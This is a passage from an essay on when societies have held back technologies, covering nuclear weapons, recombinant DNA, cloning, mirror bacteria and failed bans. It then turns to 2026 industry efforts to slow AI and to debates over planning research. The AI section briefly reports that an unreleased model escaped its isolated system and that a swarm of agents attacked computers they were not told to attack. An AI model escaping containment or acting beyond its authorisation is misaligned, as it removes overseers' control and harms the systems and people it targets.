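The restraint came mostly from scientists and regulators. As AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains, a committee that approves a risky medical trial will be blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if the trial succeeds. Nobody will hold it to account for rejecting a good trial, so it has a strong incentive to refuse. Climate scientists and campaigners prevented even small geoengineering experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, although showing this would have required experiments. The taboo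 on geoengineering proved fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Limiting a technology's use can also hold back its development. Like most new technologies, nuclear power plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply and safely. Plants stayed expensive, which gave utilities even less reason to order them.

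However, the sums in the table overstate the incentive for any one actor, which AI Impacts regards as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Vaccines that arrived a month earlier would have saved many thousands of people, but Pfizer might have earned little more from them. Any one actor may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The cases do show that a regulator with legal authority and public support can keep a rich company away from a technology, but not that it should. AI Impacts thinks, for example, that the American safety rules for nuclear power are badly mistaken.

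### Nuclear weapons programmes

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, so at least 22 left no lasting arsenal. Some of these governments only considered the idea, and others did not stop willingly. Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

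Sweden gave up nuclear weapons willingly. Its defence researchers began studying the bomb in 1945, and by the late 1950s they thought they could build one within several years. The supreme commander wanted it as protection against the Soviet Union. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the weapon, so the government put off the decision and let research continue. Meanwhile, the armed forces realised that funding the bomb would mean giving up conventional weapons, and many officers lost interest. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and has kept to it since. It belonged to no alliance at the time, although its planners privately counted on American help in a war.

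South Africa gave up nuclear weapons it had already built. It had six complete bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to end the programme. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the bombs were an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Critics suspect that the white government also did not want a black government to inherit them. Engineers had dismantled all six by 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about them in 1993.

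In the 1970s, South Korea's government planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It dropped the purchase because the United States pressured it by putting American support, including military protection, in doubt.

How much a country loses by giving up nuclear weapons depends on future wars that may not happen. By 1996 Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had independent control of the warheads, so experts disagree about how much protection it lost.

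A government evidently has considerable practical control over its own nuclear weapons programme, which needs large plants, many years and public funding. It can use that control most easily when it feels fairly safe or has a powerful protector. None of these decisions affected the arsenals of the nine states that kept nuclear weapons.

### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. That July, eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, everybody complied. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

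The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with precautions that increased with risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as experiments continued without causing the feared harm.

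The rules on recombinant DNA hindered some researchers more than others. In 1978 several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, a new company, was exempt from the strictest rules because it assembled the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and it was the first to produce human insulin.

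Asilomar, often cited as a model, took place under unusually favourable conditions. The field was small, its leaders knew one another, most of them depended on public grants, and they were asking for a delay rather than a permanent ban. The leaders also left biological weapons off the agenda. By then the Soviet Union was using the same techniques in a secret weapons programme, in breach of a convention it had signed in 1972. The scientists controlled when and how their own community used recombinant DNA, but they could not stop a state from using it for war.

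Human reproductive cloning has gone undeveloped for decades. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Dozens of countries have since outlawed it. The United States has no federal ban because Congress could not agree on whether to forbid cloning embryos for research as well, but no American clinic is known to have produced a cloned child. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that it had produced one but never provided evidence.

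People have given up little in almost thirty years of restraint on human cloning. Most infertile couples can use IVF or a donor, and for much of that time cloning a person was not medically feasible anyway. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys two decades later, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 females to get two healthy babies. Any doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages and perhaps severe disabilities in the children. A related norm came under more pressure and did not hold. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, which may discourage others but came too late to prevent the births.

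### The American supersonic airliner

Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner in 1963, to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France were developing. The government chose Boeing's design and agreed to pay most of the development costs. To find out whether people would tolerate sonic booms, it had military jets fly over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed in 1964. The jets produced 1,253 booms in six months, and at the end about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them.

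Campaigners against noise joined economists who thought the American supersonic airliner would lose money, and members of Congress who objected to the subsidy, in opposing the project. Supporters replied that America would lose the market to the Europeans and the Soviet Union. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion. Boeing laid off thousands of people. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

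The feared defeat by foreign competitors never came. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, only fourteen entered airline service, and the British and French governments never recovered what they had spent. Congress made a real choice when it stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, but that choice also spared the country a commercial failure. Congress would have found it much harder to stop an airliner that Boeing wanted to build with its own money.

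The overland ban probably also did a larger, less visible harm. It limited speed rather than noise, so an American manufacturer could gain nothing at home from designing a quieter supersonic aircraft. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without a boom audible on the ground, and in June President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the 52-year-old ban.

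### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes hardly break them down.

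Mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems and the viruses that keep bacteria in check recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. If mirror bacteria escaped and found enough food, they might infect people, animals and crops with little to stop them. In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science*. They thought that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and said that nobody should do so unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

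Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. As of 2026, nobody has made mirror bacteria, and the restraint still consists mainly of promises by researchers and funders, with no treaty. Researchers have given up very little so far, since work on mirror molecules continues. The difficult argument is about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a laboratory produce long mirror proteins cheaply. They would be valuable for making drugs but also a major step towards a living mirror cell.

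The scientists stopped work on mirror bacteria early, when Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control. Stopping cost them a few grants, and they had unusually good grounds for fearing the harm before anybody had seen it. But nobody yet knows how to build a mirror bacterium, so their restraint has not been tested. Once it is possible, a single laboratory that builds one will be enough to defeat the effort, and more laboratories will probably be capable of it by then.

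### Bans that failed

Barnett and his co-authors think such cases mislead people about how much control they have, and they cite three attempts that went wrong. In one, Catholic monarchs tried to restrain the printing press with licences and censorship, but Protestantism grew anyway. Francis I of France banned all printing in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he backed down within weeks. French Protestants could also smuggle in books from Geneva. Monarchs elsewhere had more success than the essay suggests. Protestantism almost disappeared from Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition policed both books and their readers. These rulers mostly wanted to decide what the press printed, and some of them largely succeeded. Hardly any wanted to get rid of it, since it printed their own laws and prayer books.

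Britain tried to keep its textile machinery to itself. From 1774 Parliament restricted the export of tools and machines for making cloth, and it forbade skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed for New York without telling anyone his trade. By the end of 1790 he had machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island, built largely from memory. Customs searches could not detect such knowledge, and other people smuggled out parts and drawings. Parliament let workers leave from 1824 and gave up the remaining controls on machinery in 1843.

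The third attempt concerned encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only software with short keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him, although Barnett and his co-authors write that it prosecuted developers. Zimmermann's supporters published the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan.

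In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. Few people bought it, and the following year a researcher found a way to use its encryption without giving officials access. The government relaxed most of its restrictions on exporting encryption in January 2000. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak keys those rules had required for exported software, and that attackers could trick the sites into using them.

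### Substitutes, slow gains and ease of copying

To explain why some restraint succeeds, Barnett and colleagues compare nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, but nothing else does what a nuclear weapon does, so many states built them and kept them. People can resist a technology, on this account, only if they have a good substitute or if the gain from it would come slowly. The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which firms could replace, fits this rule as well. Drago's complaint was that its defenders can always adjust it after the fact. One way to guard against this is to apply the same two questions to every case:

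| Technology | Good substitute? | Quick gain for whoever goes ahead? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, Sweden | Partly | Yes | Given up |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Short pause, then rules |
| Human cloning | Mostly | No | Not developed |
| US supersonic airliner | Yes | No | Given up |
| Mirror bacteria | Mostly | No | None so far |
| Printing | No | Yes | Spread |
| Textile machinery | No | Yes | Spread |
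| Strong encryption | No | Yes | Spread |

The entries are judgements, and someone else might change a few of them, but the explanation fits them rather well. Nobody held back a technology for long when it had no substitute and brought quick benefits. Recombinant DNA also fits, because Barnett et al. accept that people can delay or regulate such a technology.

Nuclear weapons don't fit this rule well. They offer an immediate military advantage that nothing else provides, yet most of the states that considered them went without. The American guarantee to South Korea can fairly be called a substitute for a bomb, but the United States supplied it on purpose, partly to stop its allies from building bombs of their own. If governments can create the conditions in which others hold back, the rule describes one of the ways people exercise control rather than a limit on it. South Africa is even harder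 to fit to the rule, since it had already paid for its weapons. Its leaders gave them up because their security had improved, much as Japan's rulers could neglect firearms while no rival threatened them.

We also can't tell from the table whether substitutes made the difference, because the three failures share two other features. One person could carry the essential part across a border in a book, on a disk or in their head, whereas a bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium and plants that are difficult to hide. In all three failures, the government was also trying to keep for itself, or to supervise, a technology it wanted and used, rather than to give it up. Those it excluded could see from this how valuable the technology was. With so few cases, we can't separate these explanations, and they may all be partly right.

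### The attempt to slow AI

Maas thought in 2022 that advanced AI lacked most of the features that had helped restraint in the past. Projects that governments abandoned were often far from completion, had no profitable uses along the way, and were run by a single institution. Several AI companies are competing, and they can sell each improvement as they make it. AI Impacts noted the further difficulty that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power station is recognisable from early in its construction.

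In 2026 some of the leading AI companies began to slow down, or at least to say that they should. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from the isolated system it was running in. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an agreement that included authoritarian governments. He thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

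Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals for pacing development that the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how difficult it is to get every leading developer to accept the same one.

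Anthropic then took some steps alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) revealed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei proposed legislation requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, but he still called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

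The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. The group suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day rule would do more if the company kept to it throughout, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

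These figures come from a model of unprecedented events, so the ratios are more reliable than the number of days. They suggest that a delay can be a large sacrifice for the company that makes it and hardly noticeable to everyone else. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the median gain is less than one hundredth of the year or more that he had hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85.

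Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has given anything up. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would use its computers for the next stage of work on the same models. Evaluators inside the company could answer that question, which is one reason they matter to any agreement between rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the more basic concern that Anthropic, by staying among the leaders so that others will copy its safety practices, also gives them a reason to go faster.

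OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which the industry would raise as it became more confident in safety. They argued that shared standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind. They did not explain who would enforce the limit, and OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the measure they suggested is hard to compare between companies.

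Companies that try to agree on a limit among themselves may also be breaking the law. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of customers across the United States. They say that the executives' public statements of 12 September amounted to a deal between competitors, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence that the coordination began earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to make such discussions between companies possible.

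Antitrust law exists to stop rival firms from agreeing to compete less, which is what collective restraint requires. A court that sided with the subscribers would remove one way for these companies to turn control in principle into control in practice, but would leave two others. The subscribers do not object to each company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A federal law could bind every American developer at once, but not developers in China, whose models Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Lifland believes that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, and that the United States will therefore probably need an agreement with China.

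## Planning research and invention around human needs

In the 1930s a group of British scientists wanted governments to plan research by starting from human needs, such as food and health, and working back to the science that could meet them. The most influential of them was John Desmond Bernal, a crystallographer and a communist. His main opponent was Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and was horrified by its attempts to direct research.

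### Bernal's case for planning

Bernal set out his proposals in a long book, *The Social Function of Science*, in January 1939. An essay he had published under the same title, *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938), gives the argument more briefly:

1. Hunger, most disease and long hours of unpleasant work continue, although people already have the technical means to end them.
2. Research could probably remove other evils that still look incurable, if somebody paid for a serious effort.
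3. The existing economic system does not direct research to these tasks.
4. Scientists already work for a common purpose without taking orders, so a society can organise research consciously without destroying it.
5. Society should therefore plan science for human welfare.

Bernal's first premise supports his conclusion less than he thought. If people already know how to feed everyone, they need a different economic policy more than different research. His complaint about how research is directed is stronger. Occam's Typewriter's *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025) quotes the book's description of British funding, in which somebody who knows the prime minister suggests helping a particular branch of research, and so research carries on.

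Bernal expected science to supply "a continuous series of unpredictable radical changes" in techniques, and he wanted society to be ready to fit them to its needs. He also thought that advice rather than orders should guide scientists. But this approach depends on people in power listening to advice they dislike. In the Soviet Union, which Bernal admired, Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the authorities dismissed or imprisoned geneticists who disagreed. Bernal defended Lysenko's theories, which badly damaged his own reputation.

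### Polanyi's case against it

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, hardly any of them will fit together. The helpers do much better if they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because every piece that someone places shows the others what they can try next. Nobody has to direct them. Polanyi's argument runs as follows:

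1. Scientists coordinate their work by responding to one another's published results.
2. The specialist working closest to a problem is the best judge of the next step.
3. A central authority would replace many such judgements with its own, which would be less well informed.
4. Nobody can foresee how science will advance, and it is even harder to foresee the practical uses of each advance.
5. An authority can therefore stop science but cannot steer it towards chosen benefits.

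In his words, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

He illustrated the fourth premise with a story about himself. On a BBC programme in January 1945, somebody asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Seven months later the United States dropped two atomic bombs, whose energy came from a loss of mass that Einstein's theory describes.

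Polanyi is right that Einstein could not have planned for the bomb in 1905. But after chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists such as Rotblat soon saw that a weapon might be possible. While Polanyi and Russell were on the air, more than 100,000 people were secretly working on the bomb under a government plan. This history shows that planners can do a great deal once the basic discoveries exist, but that they cannot choose a distant use before then, which is much like the conclusion Popper's argument supports.

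Polanyi's other evidence was an attempt to fill gaps in British research. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which subjects universities were neglecting. Committees of scientists drew up lists, and a year later the society sent the universities seven main recommendations. One called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester told Polanyi about it, although he was the university's professor of physical chemistry. He concluded that a central authority could not improve on universities that simply appointed the best scientists they could attract. But universities were free to ignore the Royal Society, which could neither fund its recommendations nor enforce them, so the episode is weak evidence about what a central authority with money and power could do.

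The philosopher Márta Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, points out that the argument depends on a sharp distinction between pure and applied science. Polanyi thought pure science develops a single body of ideas by its own logic, while technology makes separate attempts to serve a lasting purpose such as lighting, first with the candle, then the gas burner, then the electric lamp. Outsiders can set such a purpose without doing harm. Fehér adds that the jigsaw analogy shows at most that direction is unnecessary, and that Polanyi needs further arguments to show it is harmful. Polanyi himself excluded the "vast amount of scientific work" in industrial and government laboratories from his argument. So even if he was right about pure science, he left most of technology open to planning.

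### Hayek on knowledge that planners lack

The economist Friedrich Hayek had an argument that does apply to technology. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, says that everyone agrees there should be planning, and that the dispute is about who should do it. His reasons for leaving it to many separate people are these:

1. A good plan for the economy has to use knowledge that is scattered among all its members.
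2. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty.
3. Statistics leave such details out, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.
4. Circumstances change daily, so somebody has to act on the details quickly.
5. The people on the spot should therefore decide, and prices can tell them what they need to know about everyone else.

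Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to another metal, although hardly any of them know about the mine. A planning office would have to find out what each manufacturer could use instead.

This is a powerful argument against running a whole economy from one office, but a much weaker one against planning research. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of *scientific* knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) extends the argument to tariffs and subsidies, and argues that anyone who wants to improve the economy with a few of them must explain how officials would acquire the local knowledge. But a government can pay for a malaria vaccine without knowing about every half-empty ship. It needs to know that many people catch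 malaria and that most of them cannot pay much for a vaccine. Prices convey the second fact badly, because a person with no money has no effect on them, however great her need.

Supporters of planning also reply that people with money already direct most research. Tyabji (1999), in *Science or Society?*, reads Bernal as arguing that those who pay scientists do so for their own ends, mainly to develop industrial production, and that the work they fund serves those ends. Industry's technical problems can also shape what pure research studies. Companies now do more than two-thirds of all research and development in the rich countries, and they rarely let their engineers choose problems freely.

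The reply is correct, and it refutes the idea that planning would intrude on a free republic of inventors, but it doesn't show that a single plan would work. Thousands of funders each direct part of research and invention, and none is responsible for the whole. If one backs the wrong idea, another may back the right one, whereas a single planner's mistake affects everybody. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, which opposes government research, cites a study by John Jewkes and two colleagues of 61 important twentieth-century inventions. More than half came from individuals rather than large organised teams. The study includes penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered by accident in 1928. It became a medicine for millions only in the 1940s, after a team at Oxford purified it and the American government organised about twenty companies to mass-produce it.

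By the 1960s the two sides had moved closer. A 1966 review in The New York Review of Books observed that Bernal had correctly predicted how governments would use science but wrongly assumed that only socialist governments would do so. Bernal was now praising the Soviet system for leaving science to scientists, while *Minerva*, the journal associated with Polanyi, took for granted that scientists should help to make national policy.

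### Choosing ends before means

Governments that had accepted planning still had to decide what to plan for. In *Inventing the Future* (1963), Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, wrote that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented". The longer passage in *Invent the Future* (Javed, 2019) shows that his claim was quite modest. Reasoning can only identify what is possible and how likely it looks today, and each new invention changes both. *Inventing the Future* (1971), an article named after the book, adds that Gabor wanted humanists, poets and writers, rather than scientists or machines, to choose among the possible futures.

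*You can't predict the future by inventing it* argues that Gabor's slogan is false because the most successful inventions change the world in ways nobody can foresee when they appear. This is a fair warning to inventors who think they control the effects of their inventions. But it does little to weaken the view that people should decide what they want before they invent, because planners can aim for an outcome even if they have to correct the plan along the way.

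Hasan Özbekhan, a Turkish-American planner at the System Development Corporation in California, thought that industrial societies had stopped making this decision. In *The Triumph of Technology* (1967), he objected that people had reversed the common philosophical principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They now reasoned as if "can" implied "ought", so once engineers could build something, its feasibility became the reason for building it. Özbekhan wanted planners to establish norms first and then assess what was feasible in light of them, which he thought would free policy from expediency.

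His diagnosis resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, but it came with a procedure. Erich Jantsch, an Austrian-born astrophysicist who advised the OECD, the organisation of industrial countries, distinguished two kinds of forecasting. Exploratory forecasting starts from present technology and asks where it could lead. Normative forecasting starts from a future that people want and works back to what they would have to do now. He brought Gabor, Özbekhan and others together at Bellagio in Italy in the autumn of 1968, and edited the proceedings as *Perspectives of planning* (Jantsch, 1969). A normative plan of the kind they discussed goes roughly like this:

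1. Decide what condition people ought to be in, for example that everyone in a district can reach a doctor within an hour.
2. List different ways of bringing this about, including ways that need no new technology.
3. Find out which of them people can carry out, and what each would cost.
4. Choose one and assign the work, money and deadlines.
5. Compare the results with the original aim, and revise the plan or even the aim.

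Planners determine what ought to happen in the first step, what can happen in the second and third, and what will happen in the fourth. A planner who starts with a new helicopter and then looks for patients it could carry has skipped the first two steps.

Planners of the period also tried to do this with numbers. Suppose a council must choose between a bus network and a bypass. It has two aims, helping people without cars and shortening drivers' journeys, and it gives them weights that add up to 1. It then estimates how far each project serves each aim:

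| | People without cars | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Bus network | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bypass | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If people without cars get a weight of 0.6, the buses score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 and the bypass scores 0.40. If they get a weight of 0.3, the buses score 0.45 and the bypass 0.55. The two projects tie at a weight of 0.4. The calculation is useful because the council has to state how much each group matters to use it, but it can't determine what the weights should be. Özbekhan's method has the same limitation. It gives the choice of ends its proper place in planning but doesn't settle who should make that choice. The small group of experts who met at a lakeside villa had no obvious right to make it for everyone else.

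### Apollo

The Moon landing is the standard example of a plan that worked. Between 1960 and 1973 the United States spent about $26 billion on it, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 prices. At its height the programme employed around 400,000 people, mostly in private companies, and NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. Two astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline, and ten more had done so by the end of 1972.

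Kennedy fixed the goal and the date but not the method. NASA's leaders at first favoured either sending one large rocket straight to the Moon's surface or assembling a spacecraft in orbit around the Earth. John Houbolt, an engineer well below them in rank, argued for leaving the main ship in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. His colleagues dismissed the idea, so in November 1961 he bypassed them and wrote to a senior official, and NASA adopted the plan the following summer. Polanyi and Hayek could both approve of this episode, because the man with the relevant knowledge was far from the top of the organisation. But his suggestion mattered only because a central authority had chosen the destination and could fund the mission.

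Apollo achieved its goal, but it is weaker evidence about planning for human needs because nobody chose that goal by asking what people needed. Kennedy told NASA's administrator in private that he wasn't especially interested in space and wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Polls through most of the 1960s found that many Americans, often a majority, thought the government was spending too much on space.

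### Soviet planning and OGAS

The Soviet Union was also good at missions. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949, put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, and sent the first person into orbit in 1961. The leadership gave these projects the best engineers and first claim on materials. Ordinary factories found it much harder to adopt new technology, largely because of how the plan rewarded their managers.

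A factory manager in a planned economy might have to produce 1,000 pumps this year to earn a bonus. Changing to a better pump would stop the factory for two months, so it would make only about 833 and the manager would lose the bonus. If the new process later raised output to 1,200, the planners would probably make that the next target. The manager is therefore better off making the old pump. A capitalist manager might also dislike the interruption, but would have to worry about a competitor with a better product.

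Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, hoped to rescue planning with computers. He warned that planning paperwork was growing so fast that it would eventually occupy the whole adult population. From 1962 he worked on OGAS, a network that would have connected a main centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and about 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. This would have let planners follow the economy almost as it happened. He expected it to take fifteen years and cost 20 billion roubles.

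The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, rejected OGAS at a meeting on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the full scheme, apparently because it would have given power to a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration. The Politburo approved computer systems for separate factories and ministries but not the network to connect them. The ministries then built systems that often could not exchange data.

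OGAS never ran, so it can't show whether faster data would have helped, and it doesn't prove that Hayek was right. He would have had good reason for doubt, because managers who understated what their factories could produce to get easy targets could have done the same through a terminal. The project failed because of divisions inside the government. The state was supposed to make one plan for everybody, but its ministries competed for money and influence and treated a shared network as a threat. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, got universities and companies to cooperate on the network that became the internet.

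### The Lucas Plan

In the mid-1970s Lucas Aerospace, a British company that did about half its business with the military, was cutting jobs. Tony Benn, the industry secretary, encouraged the company's shop stewards, the workers' elected union representatives, to draw up their own plan. They asked some 180 outside experts and institutions in writing what else the workforce could make, but hardly any sent useful ideas. The stewards then sent a questionnaire to the company's factories, asking about skills and machines and what people thought they *ought* to be making.

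The replies produced about 150 product ideas, which the stewards published in January 1976. They included heat pumps, wind turbines, portable kidney machines, a vehicle for children with spina bifida, a bus that could run on roads and railways, and a petrol-electric hybrid engine. Benn had moved to another department by then. The company rejected the plan within months, saying it would stay with its existing business, and the government did not press it to reconsider. Workers and sympathetic academics built a few prototypes, including the road-rail bus. In 1981 the company dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the main organisers.

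The plan came from a factory floor, but it followed Özbekhan's order of ends before means. Hayek's argument also lends it unexpected support, because the stewards collected the scattered knowledge of skills and idle machines that he thought central planners could not get. Several of the plan's ideas look far-sighted now that hybrid cars, heat pumps and wind turbines are large industries.

However, nobody tested most of these ideas in a market, and an idea can be right decades early without leading to a product that people can afford. Kidney patients needed more machines, but the National Health Service would have had to find the money for them. The workers could describe what they wanted to make and knew how to make much of it, but they had no control in practice because the company's directors decided how to invest its money.

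### Why the Moon was easier

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson examined why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts, a question many Americans were asking. Lack of money was only part of the answer. Everyone could agree on whether an astronaut had landed, and engineers understood the physics. Nobody knew as reliably how to make a failing school succeed, and parents, teachers and taxpayers disagreed about what success would be. According to an undated essay in The New York Review of Books, most writing about the control of technology had the same gap, because it lacked any clear idea of the society that technology ought to help bring about.

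Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz later turned this into a test for when technology can fix a social problem. The technology should contain most of the causal link between the problem and its solution, people should be able to measure the result without much dispute, and research should start from a technique that already works to some extent. Vaccines pass this test and work in much the same way in a rich country's hospital and a village clinic, whereas the success of a method for teaching children to read depends heavily on the teacher and the school.

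Even a vaccine cannot meet a need by itself, because people have to agree to take it. In 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop one against COVID-19. It supported several candidates at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which would work, which was a sensible way to deal with unpredictability. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. But in May 2023 nearly a fifth of Americans had still not had a single dose. Apollo did not have this difficulty, because the landing did not require the public to do anything differently.

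Mission-oriented innovation policy tries to give social aims the kind of definite goal that Apollo had. In a 2018 report for the European Commission, Mariana Mazzucato, the economist most closely associated with the policy, proposed that governments turn a broad challenge into a mission with a measurable target and a date. For example, "act on climate change" could become "a hundred carbon-neutral cities by 2030." She also proposed that governments fund many competing projects instead of picking one solution. This leaves the methods open, which answers part of Hayek and Polanyi's objections to central direction. Mazzucato also wants citizens to help choose the missions, which addresses the question of authority that Özbekhan left open.

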